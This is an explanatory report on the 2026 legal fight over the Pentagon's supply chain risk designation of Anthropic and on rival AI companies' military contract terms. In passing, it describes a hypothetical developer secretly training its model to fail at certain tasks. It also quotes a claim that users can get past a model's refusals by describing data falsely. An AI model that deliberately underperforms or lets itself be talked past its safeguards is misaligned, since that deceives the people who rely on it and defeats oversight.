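Henderson started from the ordinary rule that a general word in a legal list takes its meaning from the specific words around it. This list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The law's history supported this reading, since Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" in the supply chain. Anthropic had written its limits into a contract and defended them openly.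 She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

Henderson also described how the majority's definition would affect other suppliers. On the majority's view, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. A company that is open about its limits and enforces them reliably would therefore be the clearest case of a supply chain risk. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

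### What each reading would cover

The three examples below show how far apart the judges are. No judge ruled on these examples, so the answers apply the judges' reasoning to new facts. Katsas and Henderson were interpreting Section 4713, and Lin was interpreting Section 3252.

| Would the definition of supply chain risk cover this? | Katsas | Henderson | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's contract openly bans one use of its model | Probably, if the developer can enforce the ban | No | No |
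| A developer secretly trains its model to fail at certain tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer counts as an adversary |
| A program locks out extra users once a customer reaches the number it paid for | Yes, on the dictionary meanings | No | No |

A contract ban doesn't change the software, so it fits Katsas's definition only if the supplier can also make the product refuse, for example by training the next version to match the contract. A company whose model never refused anything could argue that it had not manipulated the model. But Katsas counted the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms as part of the risk, so the company could not be confident of winning.

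All three judges would cover the hidden limit, which is close to what Congress had in mind.

The user cap shows how broad the majority's definition is. A software company that programs its product to block additional users is manipulating and denying in the dictionary sense. The rest of the law protects the company, because the Pentagon would have to find that national security required the exclusion and that milder measures, such as paying for more users, were not available. Katsas would surely see a difference between a billing rule and a model that might refuse an order in combat. But his definition covers both, and he reviewed Hegseth's findings on the law's other requirements leniently.

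Henderson's reading also has a drawback. It would limit the Pentagon to ordinary purchasing rules when dealing with an honest developer, even though a model that refuses in the middle of an operation puts troops in the same danger whether or not its developer was honest. Anthropic argued that those rules were enough.

### Reactions and the request for a rehearing

CCIA, a technology trade association, expressed concern about the D.C. Circuit's ruling the day it was issued, in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026). In a longer analysis a week later, it argued that the court had turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement", and warned that suppliers could no longer rely on ordinary, openly stated license terms. CCIA represents companies that sell software under such terms, so its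 alarm is unsurprising, but it matches what Henderson said.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. He argued that hearings and reports show that Congress had different threats in mind. Frazier concedes that such history does not settle what a law means. Many judges give it little weight when they think the text is clear, so his argument will mostly persuade those who already find "otherwise manipulate" ambiguous.

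On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. The petition makes four arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026):

- The majority's definition gives the defense secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
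- Hegseth skipped the required notice by claiming urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- Anthropic received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". In 2001 and 2010 the D.C. Circuit had held that the government owed such groups notice and a chance to respond before it designated them.
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words about the company's "ideology", although Lin had found direct evidence of it.

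Anthropic's argument about notice may be the most useful for getting a rehearing. The full court is supposed to rehear a case when a panel departs from the court's earlier decisions, and Anthropic can point to several. The definition of supply chain risk matters more to other companies, but the D.C. Circuit had never interpreted it before, so the panel could not have contradicted precedent on that point.

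Appeals courts rarely grant petitions for rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it has let them stand. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it, which they declined to do in April.

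The outcome of the San Francisco case could also change on appeal. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal of the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since made a final decision, and any appeal of it would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Earlier in 2026, that court sided with the government in a retaliation case brought by a federal employees' union. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile remarks in it appeared in talking points that accompanied an executive order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the directives themselves. The government's best chance is probably to separate the formal designation from the posts that contained the insults. Anthropic has said it is considering all its options, which could include the Supreme Court, and WIRED expected years of appeals over both rulings, Bot Mutiny reported.

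### What the rulings bind now

Each step the government took against Anthropic now has a different legal status:

| Government action | Legal status after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's directive to all agencies | Lin permanently barred the agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive, including the secondary boycott | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin set it aside |
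| Designation under Section 4713 | In force |
| Removal order | Section 4713 designation still supports it; Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude again, and military contractors may use it in work for other customers but not for the Pentagon.

The rulings affect other companies differently. Lin's ruling binds the agencies she ruled against, but other judges do not have to follow a trial court's reasoning. The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 applies nationwide, because no other court may review these exclusions. It also applies beyond the Pentagon, since the heads of other agencies have the same power over their own suppliers. An official who wants to exclude a company over its usage policy now has good reason to use Section 4713 rather than Section 3252.

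Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in Lawfare early in the dispute that the designation would not survive "first contact with the legal system". Their prediction held in the San Francisco court, largely for the reasons they gave. But their main argument about the text depended on the word "adversary", which Section 4713 does not contain. Henderson was the only member of the D.C. Circuit panel to accept an argument like theirs about that law's history.

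## What terms did rival AI companies accept?

By May 2026, while Anthropic fought its exclusion in court, eight other companies had signed agreements letting the Pentagon use their technology on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the condition Anthropic had refused. OpenAI published part of its contract, which limits surveillance of Americans, and says it keeps technical control over its models. Google reportedly accepted weaker wording on surveillance and weapons and promised to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. Much less is public about the terms xAI and the other suppliers accepted.

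### Three kinds of limit

AI companies tend to describe their limits on military use in similar words, but the limits themselves work in different ways:

- A limit that restates the law forbids only what is already illegal or against the government's own policy. The Pentagon gives up nothing by accepting it, and the limit usually loosens when the law or policy does.
- A limit that goes beyond the law forbids something legal. Anthropic's two restrictions were of this kind. If the customer breaks such a limit, the supplier can complain, sue or stop supplying, but only afterward.
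- A technical limit makes a use difficult or impossible. A developer can train its model to refuse, run software that screens requests, or keep the model on computers from which it cannot do the job.

The difference matters because the law leaves room for both uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out. Agencies may legally buy Americans' data in bulk and have AI analyze it, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law bars the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

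The table shows what was public about the classified agreements when Warren wrote her letter. She complained that the department had released almost no details.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Google | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of classified deal (2026) | February 27, amended March 2 | By February 23 | April 27 | Announced May 1 |
| Unclassified use | Yes, under an earlier deal | Yes, under an earlier deal | Yes, under an earlier deal | Unknown |
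| Lawful use | "all lawful purposes" | "all lawful use" | "any lawful government purpose" | "lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unknown | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | Must not direct them where law or policy requires human control | Unknown | "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Unknown |
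| Who judges compliance | The Pentagon interprets the law; OpenAI says it can check for violations itself | Unknown | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Unknown |
| Technical control the company keeps | Runs its own safeguards, on cloud servers only, by its own account | Unknown | Must adjust its safeguards at the government's request | Unknown |
| Kind of limit | Restates the law on weapons; may go beyond it on surveillance; some technical limits | None known | Goes beyond the law in wording, but apparently not binding | None known |

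### xAI signed first

Before the dispute, OpenAI, Google and xAI already had models on the military's unclassified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that all three had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that work. The lawful-use standard hardly mattered there. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that staff would be making PowerPoint slides a little faster, not developing autonomous weapons. The same standard permits much more on the classified networks, which carry the military's most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations.

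By February 19, xAI had told officials that it would accept "all lawful use" at any classification level. Four days later, a defense official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement for its Grok model, according to Axios's *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety. xAI did not answer Axios's questions. It may have negotiated limits in private, but none has been reported.

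xAI had also bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's part in that contest was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control and target selection. Google withdrew from a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company can therefore stay out of weapons projects while selling the military a general-purpose model, but it then has less say over what the military does with that model.

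### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, the uses Anthropic refused to permit (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On February 27, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Four days earlier, an Axios source had described the two sides as "not close to getting a deal".

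OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The published contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It permits use "for all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban doesn't apply where no law or policy requires it. On surveillance, the February version required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, an executive order and its own directives. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans'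 private information "as consistent with these authorities". These terms all restate existing law and policy.

OpenAI presented that as enough. It said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. Amodei had refused to rely on the same assurance because he thought existing law permitted too much.

#### Would the limits survive a change in the law?

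OpenAI said its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the limits would remain even if the government later relaxed its rules. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording does not fix the law as it stood at signing. Courts normally read such phrases as referring to the law in force when the parties act. In *Winstar*, a 1996 case about failing savings banks, the Supreme Court held that a promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" covered statutes that Congress passed later. Companies that want to fix the law at signing use an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI published none. The contract does cite the January 2023 version of the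 weapons directive, but only to describe the required testing.

Some of the other cases Howard and Versweyveld cite support their argument less well. In one, a couple lost the free lifetime railroad passes they had received in 1871 because Congress banned such passes in 1906. That case and several others show that a contract cannot protect anyone from a stricter law. The worry about OpenAI's contract, however, is that the Pentagon will loosen its own policy, and a customer can normally promise to accept stricter limits than the law imposes. The Pentagon had made such a promise in its earlier terms with Anthropic. Howard and Versweyveld are probably still right about the result, because OpenAI does not appear to have obtained that promise in writing.

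Other lawyers read the February terms the same way. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI summarized them as permission to use the AI for all lawful purposes, plus a duty to follow Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called everything after the lawful-use permission "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

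#### The March 2 amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the contract within three days. Under the new wording, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also said it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that it buys.

The government may legally buy and analyze such data, so this limit seems to go beyond what the law requires. It addresses the main objection to the February version, but lawyers found several ways the Pentagon could read it more narrowly.

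The new ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), an expert on government procurement law, reads this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* as tying the ban to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, the amendment too would mostly restate the law.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could matter even more. Intelligence agencies distinguish between targeting Americans and collecting their data "incidentally" while looking for something else. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data the military's Special Operations Command bought in bulk. If only 1% of the users were American, the command would have acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

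Laperruque also asks whether the ban covers searching data that the government already holds. The government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not looking up an American in an existing database. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, which should help OpenAI in such a dispute, but it does not define "tracking" or "monitoring".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction because those agencies have access to bulk data. He asks whether an intelligence officer on a joint task force could use the model, or ask another unit to run a search. The restriction does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI published, so its exact terms are unknown.

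The amendment makes it harder to explain why Anthropic's talks failed. According to Amodei, near the end of those talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found that "very suspicious", because the phrase described the use that worried Anthropic most. Days later, the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on wording about purchased data. The Pentagon may have softened its position, or it may believe that a ban on "deliberate" tracking still allows it to analyze data in bulk. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other suppliers any terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

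### OpenAI's technical controls and Amodei's "safety theater" memo

OpenAI's stronger claim is that it does not depend on the contract alone to enforce its red lines. The military reaches its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of protections around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers itself and use them to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

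OpenAI contrasted this with other developers that had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Anthropic's arrangement with the military. Axios reported that OpenAI had also lifted ordinary safeguards in its unclassified work for the Pentagon, but OpenAI said it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security tasks.

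Amodei attacked the deal within hours in a memo of about 1,600 words to Anthropic's staff. The news site The Information published the memo on March 4. He wrote that in military settings, safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the deal "straight up lies".

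His technical argument was that a model has too little information to determine whether a use is acceptable. It cannot determine whether a person will review its answer before anyone fires a weapon. Given a list of phone locations, it cannot determine whether the phones belong to Americans or whether the owners consented. Users can often get past a refusal by describing the data falsely.

Any attempt to block domestic surveillance with a classifier faces a serious problem, because requests to analyze a million Americans' movements may be nearly identical to requests to analyze a million foreigners' movements. Running the model in the cloud does not help either, since surveillance analysis normally takes place in data centers.

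OpenAI has a better answer on weapons. It says that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge" deployment, meaning a model that runs on the device itself, which its contract does not provide. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a distant data center, even if someone has deceived that model into cooperating. OpenAI may not be giving up much, though. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to fit in a drone. A cloud model can also still help choose targets for other weapons. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran war through Palantir's Maven system.

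OpenAI's contractual and technical protections therefore complement each other only partly. The contract merely restates the law on weapons, but cloud-only access adds a real obstacle. The technical controls on surveillance are weak, so Americans' privacy depends mainly on how the Pentagon interprets the amendment.

Amodei's 80% figure was a rival's guess, made just after OpenAI announced its deal. He was skeptical partly because Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and he thought Palantir mainly wanted to placate Anthropic's employees. But according to a person who knew OpenAI's plans, the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon deal, so Palantir's offer is weak evidence about the safeguards OpenAI builds itself.

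In the memo, Amodei also gave a political explanation for the dispute, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. This is consistent with Amodei's explanation but does not show that the donation affected the contract. In an apparent reply to Amodei, Altman said that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

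On March 5, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Michael still cited the memo in his March 17 declaration supporting the government's case against Anthropic. The memo cannot have influenced the supply chain risk designation, because The Information published it the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

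#### Who would win a disagreement?

Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical controls may be its most meaningful protection, since they could stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she asks which part of the agreement prevails if those controls block a lawful use. Hegseth's January memo suggests how the Pentagon would answer, since he told the department to use models free of constraints on lawful military applications.

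Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI had already announced its main protection, a set of safeguards, but that same week Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said that their terms "are still being negotiated". The terms were supposed to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

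OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The type of contract, which OpenAI has not disclosed, determines whether it could do so quickly. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules, so the supplier has whatever remedies it negotiated. In either case, the contested use would probably be over before anyone ruled on it.

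The Pentagon seems to have accepted that OpenAI can interfere with a model in use, which it had wrongly feared Anthropic could do. OpenAI says it controls and updates the safeguards on a running system. Tillipman suggests that the government agreed because the contract lets the government interpret the law, and because the arrangement looks like an agreement rather than a constraint. The September appeals court ruling made OpenAI's position legally riskier. Judge Katsas held that a developer can "manipulate" its product by making it refuse requests, and safeguards that block lawful uses would seem to fit that description better than a written promise does.

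#### OpenAI's position on the designation

OpenAI opposed the supply chain risk designation and said it had told the government so. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. LaRossa told a conference that OpenAI was working to have the designation removed.

Amodei wrote in the memo that Altman was making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic "by undercutting our public support". Whatever OpenAI said about the designation, it did give Hegseth a replacement supplier on the day he needed one. Its request for equal terms had little visible effect, since Hegseth formalized the designation three days after OpenAI published the request.

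### Google's weaker wording

Google joined the classified networks on April 27 by amending an existing contract to cover its Gemini models. The full contract is classified, and most of what is known about it comes from The Information, which reported that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".

Under the reported wording of Google's deal, the company's technology "should not be used for" autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Unlike OpenAI's February terms, this wording does not depend on what the law already forbids. But it imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, according to experts cited by Nolan. Google also cannot veto a use, according to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

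Google gave up technical control as well. It agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). In Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any safeguard in Gemini that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract appeared to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of surveillance, but cautioned that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

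Google describes its position much as its competitors do. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weaponry. If it does, Google objects only to domestic mass surveillance that lacks such oversight.

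Google loosened its rules before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hegseth's threats came a year later, so they cannot explain that change, though they may have affected the terms Google accepted in April.

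### The eight agreements of May 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW counted seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists Oracle as the eighth. SpaceX was included because it now owns xAI.

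Among the newcomers, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source AI, though Warren noted that it had not yet publicly released a model. A customer can run an open-source model on its own computers and modify it, so if the Pentagon does that with Reflection's model, the company will have no technical way to limit how the military uses it.

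Microsoft's agreement is the most surprising, because in a March court brief the company opposed domestic mass surveillance by AI and machines that start wars on their own. By the time of Warren's letter, neither Microsoft nor the Pentagon had said that the contract rules out either use.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical language. She also asked whether the terms OpenAI published in February were still in force, since the May agreement might have replaced them, and requested answers by July 20. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the surveillance amendment still applies.

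### Did employees change the terms?

Employees at OpenAI and Google began organizing before their companies signed. In February, more than 100 of Google's AI workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to apply Anthropic's limits to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided," Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 200 employees had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The count soon passed 450, most of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in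 ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and reached nearly 900 by March 10.

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed as individuals and warned that punishing Anthropic would make American AI less competitive. A similar brief from 38 AI workers later helped Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Lin cited it as evidence that the government's actions discouraged experts from debating the risks of AI. The government did not dispute this point.

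The protest probably changed OpenAI's contract. Tillipman attributes the March 2 amendment to the public backlash, including the open letter and a user boycott that helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The employees' influence is hard to separate from the customers'. OpenAI presented the amendment as a clarification of principles it already shared with the Pentagon, but Altman conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment changed only the surveillance terms, not the weapons clause. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

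Google's employees had less success. Before the April deal, more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a new letter against classified work, according to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, by the DeepMind researcher's count. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

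In 2018, several resignations and a petition with thousands of signatures were enough to make Google give up Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened tech workers' bargaining position. Google also shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network staff had used to organize. The DeepMind researcher added that management never clearly told staff it was negotiating the contract, and that some employees did not know about the letter. By early May, Google had not publicly changed any of the terms.

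## Do the incentives now favor companies that drop their restrictions?

The incentives probably do favor dropping restrictions for most AI companies that want military work. A company that insists on a restriction the Pentagon dislikes may lose the contract, and since Anthropic's case, it could also face a penalty much larger than the contract. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and its annualized revenue still grew more than fivefold between February and October 2026. The pressure is stronger on companies that depend more on government business than Anthropic does, or that care less about the uses they restrict.

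### The race to weaken terms

Suppose one developer refuses to let the military use its model for some lawful purpose, and the Pentagon gives the work to a rival that accepts. The first company loses money to the rival, and the military can still do what that company wanted to prevent. Other developers notice and weaken their own terms before anyone asks them to.

The Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" clause is enough to start a race to drop restrictions, because it rewards whichever company accepts first. The supply chain risk designation makes refusing riskier. Together with the removal order, it took Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work, so a company that refuses can now lose customers who never objected to its terms.

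Critics have each made part of this argument. Burke Kappler, a lawyer at the trade association CCIA, wrote that the D.C. Circuit's September ruling "undermines commercial contracting autonomy" and creates risk for technology companies that want national security work. Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice. In his leaked memo, Amodei addressed the role of rivals, accusing Altman of making it easier to punish Anthropic.

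Thayer thinks the law, not the supplier, should set the limits, so he does not see weaker terms as a problem. He and the critics could agree that companies will drop their restrictions but disagree about whether that is bad.

There is also reason to doubt that terms keep getting weaker. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI "hastily" added limits on surveillance after it had won the work. If companies were simply competing to drop restrictions, OpenAI's terms would have become looser.

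Companies were already relaxing their terms to compete for defense work when the designation gave them another reason to do so. Google gave up its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and xAI accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks days before the designation.

The last step of the argument, that the restricted use goes ahead anyway, is the hardest to check. Rivals' contracts leave more room for both uses that Anthropic banned, but there is no public evidence that the military has used a rival's model for either. A company that expects the use to happen regardless may also underestimate what refusing can achieve. Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the government's purchases of Americans' data, and without that attention OpenAI would probably not have amended its contract.

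### When does refusing pay?

A company's choice can be reduced to a simple rule. Refusing pays only if

V > C + p × D

where V is what keeping the policy is worth to the company, C is the value of the lost contract, p is the chance that the government punishes the company, and D is what the punishment would cost. V includes things that are hard to price, such as customers' trust, employees' loyalty and the founders' convictions.

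Anthropic's case suggests rough values for two of these. Its agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, so C is $0.2 billion. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A low reading of that phrase puts D at $2 billion. The chances in the table are only illustrative, since one case isn't enough to estimate them.

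| Chance of punishment (illustrative) | Lost contract | Chance times penalty | Keeping the policy must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.2 billion | $0 | $0.2 billion |
| 10% | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 50% | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 100% | $0.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |

A 10% chance of punishment doubles the expected cost of refusing, and at 50% the threat accounts for five-sixths of that cost. To raise the cost from $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion without making the threat more credible, the Pentagon would have to offer a $1 billion contract, five times the original. A threat the company believes is therefore a cheaper way for the government to change its mind than a larger contract.

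Both dollar figures are rough. The $200 million is revenue, not profit, and the Pentagon might have spent less, but a first contract can lead to bigger ones. The $2 billion comes from a forecast that assumed all the government's measures would stay in force, including the ban across federal agencies and the secondary boycott.

Judge Lin has since blocked the widest measures, which lowers the likely penalty, D. The D.C. Circuit has made it easier for officials to exclude a company over its usage policy, which raises the chance of a penalty, p. If D is now $0.5 billion and p is 50%, the threshold is $0.45 billion, about the same as for a $2 billion penalty with a 10% chance. Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which could soon change these numbers again.

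Companies have other options besides the two in the rule, accepting and refusing. They can avoid military customers, which gives up the contract and gives officials less reason to punish them. They can also sign and keep a restriction that doesn't bind the Pentagon, as Google apparently did by stating what its models "should not be used for". The company gives up almost nothing by doing this, and it can tell its employees that it still has limits. So the incentives may lead companies to keep weak restrictions more often than to drop them all.

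### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic described in court both damage that had already happened and damage it forecast. It added further warnings in the prospectus for its initial public offering, published in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company expects the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end.

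| Source of business or money | What happened | What Anthropic forecast or feared |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | It canceled its contracts | No further work |
| Defense contractors and related customers | Many looked for ways to stop relying on Claude | Loss of 50% to 100% of this revenue |
| Civilian agencies | A partner paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract | No business with any federal agency |
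| Other companies | More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" | Customers delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protections |
| Investors | 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Lasting damage to the company's reputation |

The confirmed losses are much smaller than the forecasts. The court did not say how many of the 100 customers who expressed concern actually left. The partner on the Food and Drug Administration contract did switch, but it may have kept using Claude for other clients.

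Anthropic also had reasons to describe the danger in strong terms. It was asking a judge to protect it from harm, and companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, including the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity.

The forecasts were still plausible when the dispute began. In February, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so losing $2 billion would have cut it by about a seventh. The secondary boycott, which threatened the company's supply of computing power, could have done far more damage.

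### Anthropic grew anyway

By about the end of May, Anthropic's annualized revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its recent pace of sales, had reached $47 billion, according to Particle News, a news summary site. In the same period, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors, who valued it at about $965 billion. The amount raised was at least 65 times what 1789 Capital would have invested. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* noted that Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in valuation.

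Growth then slowed for a while. Deutscher (2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*) put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) considered this growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blamed underwhelming models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of how one model's data was stored, and he mentioned a possible seasonal dip. He did not cite the Pentagon as a cause. He also argued that a reported loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting rule that applied because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable.

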